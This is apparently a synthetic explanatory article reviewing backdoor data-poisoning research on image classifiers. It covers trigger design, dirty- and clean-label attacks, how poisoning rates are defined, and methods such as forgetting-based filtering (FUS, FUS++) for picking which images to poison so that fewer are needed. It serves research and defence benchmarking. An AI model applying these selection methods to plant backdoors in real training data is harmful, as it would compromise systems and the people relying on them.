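# Random and targeted selection of poisoned training images in backdoor attacks, and what "fraction of data poisoned" measures

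## What is a backdoor attack on an image classifier, and what does the poisoning rate count?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally until someone presents a secret signal. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from a training set of labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For an image classifier, the secret signal is a visual pattern called the trigger. After a successful attack, the classifier sorts ordinary pictures about as well as before, but it puts pictures that carry the trigger into the target class, which the attacker picked in advance.

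In data poisoning, the attacker alters a small part of the training set, and the victim trains on it without knowing. This requires far less access than editing the finished model's parameters directly. Large image collections are expensive to gather and label, so people often assemble them from sources they cannot verify, which gives an attacker the chance to add poisoned images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack for a victim who outsources the training, so the attacker controlled the training run as well as the data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker only adds a few pictures to the training set of a face-recognition system, and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data.

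### One attack from start to finish

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, and their version with "bird" as the target class is a simple example.

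The attacker first picks some training images, usually at random. Suppose they pick 75, including trucks, frogs and a horse. The attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern onto a corner of each image, changes all 75 labels to "bird", and hands over the data.

The victim then trains a network in the ordinary way, adjusting it step by step to reduce its average error over all the examples. The 75 stamped pictures are hard to learn because nothing about a truck suggests a bird. But they all have the corner pattern, so the network can match their labels by learning that the pattern means "bird". This barely increases its error on the other 49,925 images, which don't have the pattern. When the network is in use, the attacker stamps the same pattern on a new photograph of a truck, and the network classifies it as a bird. Turner and colleagues found that about 75 poisoned images were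 enough for a very effective attack.

The trigger can also be a whole picture or a physical object instead of a patch of pixels. Chen and colleagues blended a picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into each image. If x is the original image, k the cartoon and α a number between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is αk + (1 − α)x, computed pixel by pixel. A small α hides the cartoon from anyone who looks through the training data, and the attacker can use a larger one at test time, when hiding may matter less. Gu and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign detector so that a yellow square triggered the label "speed limit", then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

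### Dirty labels and clean labels

The bird example is a dirty-label attack because the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who opens the files can see the problem, since a truck labelled "bird" looks like a mistake. To test how easily such images can be found, Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits. The attacker also needs some control over the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, lists access to the labelling process as an assumption behind most backdoor work.

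In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. This is much harder to spot than an attack that changes labels, but in its basic form it is also much weaker. When Turner and colleagues added only the trigger to 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. They got better results by distorting the images slightly before adding the trigger, which made them harder for the network to recognise. With that change, 75 poisoned images gave more than 50% success on half of the classes.

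On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attacker can choose from the 5,000 training images in the target class, while a dirty-label attacker who excludes that class can choose from the other 45,000. Some dirty-label attacks don't exclude it. For example, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) draws candidates from the whole training set. About one in ten images drawn at random from all ten classes will already have the target label, so a nominally dirty-label attack that poisons 500 images may contain around 50 clean-label ones.

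### Two measures of success

An attack has to pass two tests at once. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as a conditional probability, where f is the trained model and T is the operation that adds the trigger:

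attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | true class of x ≠ target class ]

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. A picture of a bird that the model calls "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor, so on CIFAR-10 the measure uses 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. Not every definition states this exclusion. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) defines the success rate over the whole triggered test set. Read literally, that definition would give an accurate model with no backdoor a score of roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, because it would count correctly classified birds as successful attacks.

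A backdoored model must stay accurate on clean images, because Gu and colleagues assume that the user tests the delivered model on held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. Their first experiment shows that such a test can reveal very little. They poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a baseline with 99.5% accuracy. The model failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

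An attack can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other if the attacker poisons too many images. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was absent.

People who study defences often add a third number. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy and attack success rate can sum to less than 100%, because a model may assign a triggered image to a class that is neither the attacker's target nor the true one. A defence can therefore reduce attack success to zero while the model still misclassifies some triggered images.

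### What the poisoning rate divides by

The size of an attack is, most simply, the poison count: how many poisoned samples the attacker puts into the training set. Most papers report the poisoning rate instead. With U for the set of poisoned samples and N for the size of the training set,

poisoning rate = |U| / N

Researchers build the poisoned training set in different ways, and they don't all divide by the same quantity when they calculate the poisoning rate.

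In the replacement version, the attacker swaps each chosen image for its triggered copy. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a rate r as allowing the attacker to replace B = ⌊rN⌋ of the N training images with triggered and relabelled copies, where the brackets mean rounding down. The total stays at N. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% means 500 images, and the 0.04% rate that Yang and colleagues use means 20.

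In the addition version, the attacker adds poisoned images and keeps all the clean ones. Gu and colleagues pick a fraction p of the training images at random and add triggered copies alongside the originals. Xia and colleagues also add poisoned samples, and they call |U| / |D| the mixing ratio, where U is the set of poisoned samples and D is the clean set. Because D excludes the poisoned samples, the mixing ratio is larger than their share of the final training set. For example, adding 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives a mixing ratio of 1% and a share of 500 / 50,500, or 0.99%. In general, a mixing ratio r corresponds to a share of r / (1 + r).

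This difference is negligible at the rates in most recent work. An attacker who wanted 1% of the final set to be poisoned would have to add 505 images instead of 500. The difference is larger at high rates. A mixing ratio of 10% makes poisoned images 9.1% of the final set, and a ratio of 100%, which the definition in *BadNets* allows, makes them half. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defences, avoids the problem by dividing the number of poisoned samples by the total number of clean and poisoned samples, which gives the share of the final set however the attacker built it.

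Under addition, the network trains on both the clean truck labeled "truck" and its stamped copy labeled "bird", while under replacement it trains only on the stamped copy. No choice of denominator captures this difference. Chen and colleagues instead add stamped faces from a separate pool, so the clean versions of those faces are not in the training set. They mostly report counts. For their pattern triggers, they use around 50 poisoned images against some 600,000 clean ones, a mixing ratio of about 0.008%.

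Clean-label papers can mislead readers about the poisoning rate because they often report it as a share of the target class alone. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) defines its rate as the percentage of samples with the target label that receive the trigger. Multiplying this rate by the target class's share of the training set gives the fraction of the whole set that is poisoned. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the training set, so poisoning 10% of one class poisons 1% of the whole set, or 500 images. A reader who took the 10% as a share of the whole set would think the attacker had altered 5,000 images.

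A single paper can use both scales. Turner and colleagues plot their clean-label attacks against the share of the class and their dirty-label reproduction against the share of the whole training set, so 75 images are 1.5% for the former and 0.15% for the latter. They state this clearly, but a reader who takes a number from a plot may miss it.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poison count | Count divided by the original 50,000 | Share of the final set | Share of the target class |
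|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, images replaced | 500 | 1% | 1% | n/a |
| Dirty-label, copies added | 500 | 1% (mixing ratio) | 0.99% | n/a |
| Clean-label, images replaced | 500 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Clean-label, images replaced | 75 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Dirty-label, images replaced | 20 | 0.04% | 0.04% | n/a |

Dividing the poisoned share of a class by ten gives the poisoned share of the training set only if the class holds a tenth of the images, as each class does in CIFAR-10. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran clean-label attacks on 5%, 10% and 20% of a target class, both on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes of unequal size. On CIFAR-10, those rates are 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the training set. On GTSRB, they are 0.19%, 0.38% and 0.76%, because the chosen class holds only about 3.8% of the images. A clean-label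 attacker on CIFAR-10 can poison at most 10% of the training set, even by using every image in the target class.

Two attacks with the same poisoning rate, calculated with the same denominator, can still be very different because the rate measures only one of the attacker's choices.

### Which trigger, how many images, which images

In every poisoning attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, how many images to poison, and which ones. He et al. describe a pipeline in which the attacker first selects a subset of the training data and then applies the trigger to it. Most early innovations were in the trigger, which researchers made fainter, physical, or different for every image. Xia et al. treat the selection of images as a separate problem that one can work on with any trigger held fixed.

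In practice, the choice of images to poison is fairly separate from the choice of trigger. The selection method of Yang and colleagues doesn't use the trigger. It works from the clean images, the target class and the number of images to poison, and it outputs a list of image indices that an attacker can reuse with a different trigger. Other methods do use the trigger to score candidates. Xia and colleagues, for example, train on poisoned samples and track which ones the network repeatedly forgets. Even in these methods, the trigger stays the same while the chosen images change.

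The poisoning rate specifies how many images an attacker poisons, but not which ones. Suppose a dirty-label attacker on CIFAR-10 poisons 20 of the 45,000 images outside the target class. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁴ ways to choose those 20 images, and the poisoning rate is 0.04% for all of them.

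## Why do most studies poison a randomly chosen, fixed fraction of the images?

Most researchers pick a round percentage, multiply it by the size of the training set, and poison that many randomly chosen images. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, describe this as the practice in a majority of backdoor attacks. They call the percentage "heuristically determined", meaning set by rule of thumb.

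### Counts and percentages in the first two papers

Researchers were stating the poisoning budget as a proportion before backdoor attacks on neural networks existed. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier work on poisoned training sets typically assumed an attacker who could influence only a fixed proportion of the data. They dropped that limit because their attacker runs the training and can poison any number of images, but they still described the size of the attack as a proportion. On the handwritten digits, a larger proportion of triggered images raised the error on clean images and made the backdoor more reliable. The attack still worked when triggered images were "only 10%" of the training set. The digit collection has 60,000 training images, so that is at least 6,000 images, though this attacker had little reason to use fewer. For the traffic-sign detector, which used a collection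 of 8,612 images, they give neither a count nor a percentage of poisoned images.

Chen and colleagues considered a different attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team who slips in a few files, so they reported counts of poisoned images, from 5 to 1,154. They objected that most earlier work assumed the attacker could poison a large share of the data, such as 20%, which is impractical when the training set has tens of thousands of images or more. For the blended triggers, they randomly chose both the target person and the faces to poison, drawing the faces from a separate pool kept for making poisoned samples.

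The counts that Chen and colleagues report (57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154) are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down. That is how many images the network saw in each pass over the data. Some people in the collection had many more photographs than others, so each pass used 90 images of each of the 1,283 people. The paper doesn't explain the counts, but the match is too exact to be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues probably started from round percentages as well, and then reported the number of files the attacker would have to plant. The attack with 5 images is an exception. It uses noisy copies of a single photograph, so there is almost no choice of samples to make.

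### The rates that became standard

The nearest thing to an official set of rates comes from *BackdoorBench*. In its latest version, published in 2025, the benchmark includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. For the main evaluation, Wu, Chen and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. The user enters a rate and the software picks the images. The same percentage gives quite different counts on different datasets:

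| Poisoning rate (share of the whole training set) | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (50,000 images) | GTSRB (39,209 images) | Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 39 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 196 | 500 |
| 1% | 500 | 392 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,960 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 3,920 | 10,000 |

Later evaluations have reused these rates. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), which compares 16 ways of removing backdoors, uses the same software with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and cites the benchmark's findings as the reason for choosing them.

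Poisoning rates vary across the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. About 10% of the papers used a rate of 20%, and only about 5% used 0.5%. Abad and colleagues complain that researchers often choose rates arbitrarily and without a common benchmark, which makes results hard to compare.

### Reasons to draw at random

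Random selection takes very little computation. It needs a list of eligible images and a random-number generator, but no model. Yang and colleagues timed seven ways of choosing images. On CIFAR-10, random selection took less than a second and the other six took between 2 and 3,542 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the slowest took almost six hours. Wu, Han and colleagues measure computation in epochs, or full passes over the training data. In their image experiments, the victim model trains for 30 epochs. Choosing images by how often a network forgets them took 300 epochs, and their own faster method took 60.

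The computing time needed to select images is a good reason for a benchmark to choose them at random, since a benchmark has to repeat every step thousands of times. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for about 2,800 experiments, even without a slow selection step. Computing time is a weaker reason for an attacker, who only has to choose once. One method in Yang and colleagues' comparison ranks images by how much fine detail they contain. It takes 2 seconds and doesn't require the attacker to train a model, so computing time alone no longer forces anyone to choose at random.

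A better reason is that a random draw doesn't favour any particular trigger on average. If a researcher compared a faint cartoon with a corner patch but chose images that suit the cartoon, the cartoon would have an unfair advantage. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) notes that samples that work well for one attack may not work well for another.

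A random draw can still favour one trigger in a particular experiment. If the researcher draws one set of images for the cartoon trigger and another for the patch, the difference in success reflects both the triggers and the images drawn. Putting both triggers on the same images removes part of the problem, and takes no extra work if the researcher saves the list. The shared images may still happen to suit one trigger, so the comparison also needs several randomly drawn lists.

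Defenders also have reason to prefer a simple rule, because they need attacks that other people can reproduce. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) argued for a shared benchmark because researchers had tested attacks in widely different settings. "Poison 1% at random" is easy to state and program, but two people who follow it will still poison different images. *BackdoorBench* solves this by letting users download the poisoned training data, so that everyone can test a defence on the same poisoned images.

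Testing defences only against a fixed fraction of images poisoned at random has limits. A defence that stops randomly chosen poisoned images may miss carefully chosen ones, and only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that for several defences that retrain the model on a small set of clean images, attack success rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Such a defence can look worse at 5% than at 10%, so a comparison at a single rate could rank defences in the wrong order.

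### When the choice hardly shows

Few people questioned random selection, perhaps mainly because it worked. At the usual poisoning rates, many attacks already succeed close to 100% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. In Chen and colleagues' results for the Hello Kitty trigger, with α = 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test time, success was 83.0% with 115 poisoned images, 91.8% with 230 and 99.9% with 577. Above 577, even a perfect choice of images could add only about 0.1 percentage points.

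Xia and colleagues provide another example on CIFAR-10. Their method repeatedly discards some of the selected images and replaces them with random ones. One variant discards all of them at every step, so its final set is a random draw. That variant's attack success was 87.6% at a mixing ratio of 1% (poisoned images divided by clean images) and 97.0% at 3.5%, so the most that any selection rule could add fell from 12.4 percentage points to 3. Wu, Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared random selection with three rules that use a model's confidence. Most of the four methods performed similarly with 10% of the training set poisoned, but there were clear differences at 1%.

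Whether an attack gets close to the ceiling depends on the type of attack as well as the poisoning rate. When Chen and colleagues used a random-noise pattern and made it very faint at test time (α = 0.1), 1,154 poisoned images gave only 14% success. Clean-label attacks can also fall far short with several percent of the images poisoned, and the basic version that Turner and colleagues tested mostly failed even at 2.5% of CIFAR-10. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports a similar difference for text. Random selection has been good enough for dirty-label attacks, but clean-label attacks are harder and leave room for improvement.

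So the argument from the ceiling holds for dirty-label attacks with a strong trigger at 1% or more, which much of the literature studies. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often test defences against the corner patch of *BadNets* and the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues. At 0.1%, or with unchanged labels, the argument is no reason to ignore which images are chosen.

### The assumption that all images count equally

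Xia and colleagues argue that random selection "implicitly assumes" that every poisoned image contributes equally to the backdoor. Wu, Han and colleagues call this assumption naive. Both groups found in experiments that some images contribute much more than others.

Choosing images at random doesn't require assuming that they are interchangeable. Let A(S) be the attack success rate after the attacker poisons the set of images S. If all images were interchangeable, A(S) would depend only on the number of images in S, so any set of 20 would work as well as any other. If they are not, A(S) varies among sets of the same size, but it still has an average over all those sets, and random draws are the right way to estimate it.

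The assumption that images are interchangeable comes in when someone interprets the result. They might report a single draw as "the success rate at 0.04%", as if another 20 images would have given the same number. Or they might conclude that an attacker needs 500 images because 500 random ones were needed to reach 95% success, which is the more serious mistake for security. The average over random sets estimates what a careless attacker achieves. To find the smallest dangerous attack, a defender has to consider the best set that an attacker could realistically find, which may be much smaller.

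### Random from which images?

Researchers use at least three different pools for the random draw. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe the common practice as drawing from the whole clean training set, and Xia and colleagues do this too. Yang and colleagues draw only from images outside the target class. In a clean-label attack, the pool contains only images from the target class.

For a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, the first two pools differ only by the one image in ten that already has the target label, but the difference can be noticeable in a small draw. If 20 images are drawn from the whole set, there is about a 12% chance that none has the target label and about a 13% chance that four or more do. In the second case, at least a fifth of the poisoned images keep their original labels. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so only one image in 200 has the target label and the two pools are almost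 the same.

Even within one paper, the pool of candidate images can differ between methods. Wu, Han and colleagues say that their random baseline draws from classes other than the target. In the published steps of their own search, both the initial random sample and later additions come from the whole dataset. If they ran the search as written, the two methods chose from different pools. The effect is probably small, because their scoring tends to filter out images that the model already places in the target class, but a clean comparison would use one pool for both. Yang and colleagues use one pool for all seven of their methods.

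Studies often draw the poisoned samples from a smaller set than the one they use to calculate how many to poison. Yang and colleagues draw from the 45,000 non-target images of CIFAR-10 but calculate the number from all 50,000. Clean-label studies draw from a much smaller pool, the target class. By default, the text-classification study multiplies the poisoning rate by the size of the whole training set and draws that many samples from the target class. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) calculates the number in the same way for images.

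Under this convention a clean-label attacker can run out of images. Each class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, which is 1% of the dataset. At a rate of 1% the attacker must poison all of them, so random and targeted selection give the same set, and higher rates are impossible. Abad and colleagues reached this limit when they tested a clean-label attack on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Even poisoning an entire class gave a lower rate than they used for the other attacks.

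The limit may also explain an odd result in *BackdoorBench*. For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model's accuracy on the clean images set aside for a defence was 99% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 92% at 10%. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fits clean images less well when the poisoning rate is high. But if the rate refers to the whole training set, as elsewhere in the benchmark, a rate of 10% poisons the entire target class. The model would then have no clean examples of that class to learn from, and misclassifying most images from one of the ten classes would cause a drop of about this size.

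Researchers can also restrict a random draw in other ways. As controls, Yang and colleagues tried one random draw that spreads the budget evenly over the non-target classes and another that copies the class proportions of their own method's selection. Neither draw is uniform, so the description "we selected images at random" is incomplete unless it also states the pool and any such restrictions.

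### Why one draw is a weak baseline

Small random sets of images vary more than large ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that each image makes a fixed contribution to the backdoor, with a standard deviation of σ across the pool. The average contribution in a random set of B images then has a standard deviation of about σ/√B. This is 0.22σ for 20 images (0.04% of CIFAR-10) and 0.045σ, five times smaller, for 500 images (1%). Real contributions interact, so the formula is only a guide, but it explains why luck matters more when fewer images are poisoned.

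A small random sample can miss whole classes. If an attacker draws 20 images at random from the nine non-target classes of CIFAR-10, there is about a 64% chance that at least one class is missing. If that class is horses, the model never sees a horse with the trigger during training. With 500 images, the chance of missing a class is practically zero.

A single draw can therefore make random selection look much better or worse than it usually is. If a new selection method beats a single random draw by five points, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from an unlucky draw. Wu, Chen and colleagues note that attack performance often varies widely when they repeat an evaluation, and they link this to the random choice of images.

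Repeating the experiment with R different draws gives a mean and a standard deviation, s. The standard error of the mean, which measures its uncertainty, is s/√R. If s is 4 percentage points, the standard error with five draws is 1.8 points. If a rival method also has five runs with the same spread, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a gap of less than about 6 points could plausibly be due to chance. Yang and colleagues measured values of s from 0.4 to 14.7 points for random selection across six combinations of dataset and trigger.

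The standard deviation is useful because an attacker usually poisons a dataset only once, and so cares about how often a random draw fails, not about the standard error of a researcher's average. A method that averages 85% and rarely falls below 80% may be a better choice than one that averages 88% but sometimes drops to 50%.

Researchers also have to decide what to repeat. Training a network involves randomness of its own, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. If the two sources of variation are independent, the variance of a single result is roughly

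total variance = variance from the draw + variance from training

Training five times on the same poisoned images measures only the variation from training. Drawing new images before each training run measures the combined variation from selection and training, which is what a comparison of selection methods needs. Separating the two sources requires several draws and several training runs on each. Yang and colleagues repeat both selection and training in each of their five runs, and use the same random seeds for every method.

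Xia and colleagues plotted the best of 30 runs of random selection and the best of 3 runs of their own method. One run of their method requires about ten training runs, so this gave both the same amount of computing time. The comparison favors random selection. If results followed a normal distribution, the best of 30 would be about 2 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 3 only about 0.85. But the best of 30 is no longer a purely random choice, because an attacker would have to train a model on each of 30 random sets and keep the one that worked best, which is a slow form of targeted selection.

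## Do some poisoned images matter more than others?

Xia and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to make a backdoor attack more efficient by choosing which images to poison. They looked for the most useful images so that the attacker could poison fewer. Their work set out the problem that later methods try to solve, but their own method is now mostly of historical interest because Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that a far faster one outperformed it in every main comparison.

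### Selection as an optimisation problem

Let D be the clean training set, and let D′ contain a triggered copy of every image in D, labelled as the target class. The attacker picks a subset U of D′, and the victim trains on D and U together. Xia and colleagues write the attacker's task as one problem nested inside another:

choose U ⊂ D′ to maximise the attack success rate of f_θ

where θ minimises the training loss on D and U

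subject to |U| = r|D| and clean accuracy of f_θ ≥ ε

f_θ is the network with parameters θ, r is the mixing ratio (poisoned images divided by clean ones), and ε is the lowest clean accuracy the attacker will accept. The problem has two levels because the attacker controls only U. The victim's training turns U into a network, and nobody can measure the attack until that training ends.

The attacker can't test every subset, because there are about 2 × 10¹²¹⁴ ways to choose 500 images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and each test takes a full training run. The attacker also can't improve U in small steps, as one does with a network's parameters, because an image is either in the set or out of it. The victim's network is usually unknown, so the attacker has to test subsets on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker trains.

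The original formula for the training loss adds the average loss on the clean images to the average loss on the poisoned ones. At a mixing ratio of 1%, this would give each poisoned image 100 times the weight of a clean image, which ordinary training doesn't do. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, instead uses a single average over the combined set.

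### Images that the network forgets

Xia and colleagues borrowed a measure from ordinary image classification to find useful images without searching through subsets. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a point in training where a network misclassifies an example it had classified correctly one step earlier. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images were "unforgettable" in all five of their runs, meaning the network learned them and never got them wrong again. A network trained without the 30% of images that were forgotten least was about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset.

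For a poisoned sample, the "correct" answer is the target class. If x′ is the triggered image, t the target class and θ_s the parameters after step s, a forgetting event happens when

f_θ(x′) = t for θ = θ_s, but f_θ(x′) ≠ t for θ = θ_s₊₁

Xia and colleagues counted these events while training VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at a mixing ratio of 5%, or 2,500 poisoned samples. The network never forgot 66.1% of the samples, forgot 17.0% once, and forgot 16.9% at least twice.

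That is unusually little forgetting for images with wrong labels. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10, none of the relabelled images was unforgettable. About nine in ten of the poisoned samples also had a wrong label, yet the network did not forget two-thirds of them. The two experiments used different networks and training schedules, but the trigger is the most likely explanation, because it gives the network one simple rule that fits all the wrong labels.

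### The removal experiment

Xia and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten samples contributed more to the attack. They removed growing shares of the poisoned samples, either at random or starting with the least forgotten, and measured the attack success rate. Random removal lowered the success rate from the start. Removing the least forgotten samples first barely changed it until about 40% of the poisoned samples were gone. The rate began to fall between 40% and 60%, then fell quickly beyond 60%, where the removals reached samples that the network had forgotten.

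The results between 40% and 60% removal don't fit the theory well. Every sample removed up to that point had a forgetting count of zero, so if such samples were useless, attack success should have stayed flat. Either the never-forgotten samples contribute something as a group, or the count is too coarse to separate the useful ones from the rest.

The flat part of the curve is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the experiment started with the same 2,500 samples, removing 40% leaves 1,500. In the same study, 1,500 samples drawn at random gave 96.3% success, so random removal can't have lowered the success rate by more than a few percentage points by then either. The later removals are stronger evidence, as is a repeat by Li and colleagues with VGG-13, a slightly smaller network. They added a third order, removing the most forgotten samples first, which damaged the attack more than random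 removal did.

### Filtering and updating

It doesn't work well to poison a large number of images, train once, and keep the samples that the network forgot most often. When Xia and colleagues put more poisoned samples into one training run, the number that the network never forgot went up, but the number that it forgot more than once stayed about the same. They think this is because the trigger is so easy to learn that, with many examples of it, the network has little trouble with any particular image. The differences between images show only in small pools, which leave out nearly all of the candidates.

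Their answer was the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), which tests many small pools in turn. With the settings that Xia and colleagues chose, and a mixing ratio of 1% on CIFAR-10, it goes like this:

1. Draw 500 images at random from the 50,000, add the trigger and label them as the target class.
2. Train a new network for 60 epochs on the clean images and these 500, and count how often it forgets each poisoned sample.
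3. Discard the 250 samples with the fewest forgetting events.
4. Draw 250 new images at random from all the candidates and add them to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then use whatever is in the pool.

The published steps of FUS end by refilling the set with randomly drawn images. If the code follows them, half of the final 500 images are ones that FUS has never scored. The search scores 500 images in the first round and 250 new ones in each of the other nine, so it covers at most 2,750 of the 50,000 images, or 5.5%.

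When the victim used the same network and training settings as the attacker's surrogate, FUS raised attack success on CIFAR-10 by about 2 to 5 percentage points and matched random selection with 25% to 53% fewer poisoned samples. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes from ImageNet, it needed 26% to 32% fewer. Xia and colleagues also tested victims with other networks, optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates, where FUS needed 14% to 59% fewer poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 49% fewer on ImageNet-10. The selected images therefore still help when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network or training settings, but it is hard to predict how much they reduce the number of poisoned samples needed.

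These savings look much bigger than the gains in attack success because the success curve is nearly flat at the top. In one set of results, FUS reached 96.6% with 750 images. Random selection reached 96.3% with 1,500 and 97.0% with 1,750, so linear interpolation suggests it needs about 1,600 images to match FUS, a saving of 53%. With 500 images, where the curve is steeper, FUS reached 92.1%. Random selection needs about 700 images to match that, so the saving is 29%. Near the top, an error of 0.7 percentage points in measured success shifts the estimate by 250 images, so the largest savings are also the least certain.

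### Was the gain just luck?

Xia and colleagues plot the best of 3 FUS runs against the best of 30 random draws, which favors random selection. In another experiment in the same study, they made ten random draws for each of four target classes, and the best draw beat the average by only 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points. With that much spread, the best of 30 draws would typically be about 1 to 1.5 points above the average. FUS still won by 2 to 5 points, so its average gain was probably a little larger than the plots suggest.

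Plotting only the best runs still hides how much the results vary. The extended study by Li and colleagues is more informative. It tested both methods at a mixing ratio of 1% on 16 combinations of network and training settings, where random selection averaged 87.1% and FUS 92.3%. With each CIFAR-10 class as the target in turn, FUS was always ahead, by 4.9 to 8.8 points. The standard deviation of random selection was 0.5 to 2.1 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But this was a slightly improved FUS with 15 rounds, so it also used more computing.

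### What the selected images have in common

FUS tends to pick images from classes that look like the target. With "truck" as the target class, 18.8% of its picks were automobiles, and with "automobile" as the target, 19.6% were trucks. A uniform draw would give about 10% in both cases.

It matters which images the attacker picks within a class, such as which automobiles, and not just how many. Xia and colleagues drew random images in the same class proportions as the FUS selection, and success was practically the same as for an ordinary random draw. An attacker therefore can't skip the training runs by copying the class mix.

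The trigger also matters. Li and colleagues selected images to poison using one trigger and then attacked with another. Images selected with the Hello Kitty cartoon also worked well with other triggers, but images selected with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not. They conclude that a poisoned sample's value depends on the combination of image and trigger, so no fixed list of images would suit every attack.

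### FUS++ and the curvature of the loss

Training a new network in every round makes FUS slow. Li and colleagues designed FUS++ to cut the number of rounds by first throwing out images that are unlikely to help. They score each image by how sharply the loss bends between the clean image and its triggered copy:

γ(x) = ‖∇L(x + k) − ∇L(x)‖

Here k is the trigger, L is the network's loss (its error on the image), and ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. If adding the trigger hardly alters ∇L, γ is small and the loss is smooth in the trigger's direction. Computing the score takes only two backward passes through a trained network for each image. Li and colleagues tried it because the images that FUS had selected had unusually low γ.

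The 500 images with the lowest γ did better than the 500 with the highest, but both sets did worse than 500 images chosen at random. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Yang and colleagues later raised the same problem with scoring images one at a time, because the top-ranked images may resemble each other and add little to what the network has already learned. Drawing 500 images at random from the 5,000 with the lowest γ did work.

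FUS++ starts from that draw. In its first round, it trains a network on a random pool, computes γ for every image, and draws a new pool from the 5,000 with the lowest scores. In the second round, it counts forgetting events and replaces the least forgotten samples, as FUS does. Two rounds were enough, compared with 15 for FUS.

The forgetting step probably contributes very little here. FUS++ replaces a smaller share of the pool each round, equal to 0.5 − 0.4n/N in round n of N. In the second of two rounds, it replaces 10%, or 50 of 500 images. The other 450 are a random draw from the low-curvature images, so most of the benefit presumably comes from the curvature score.

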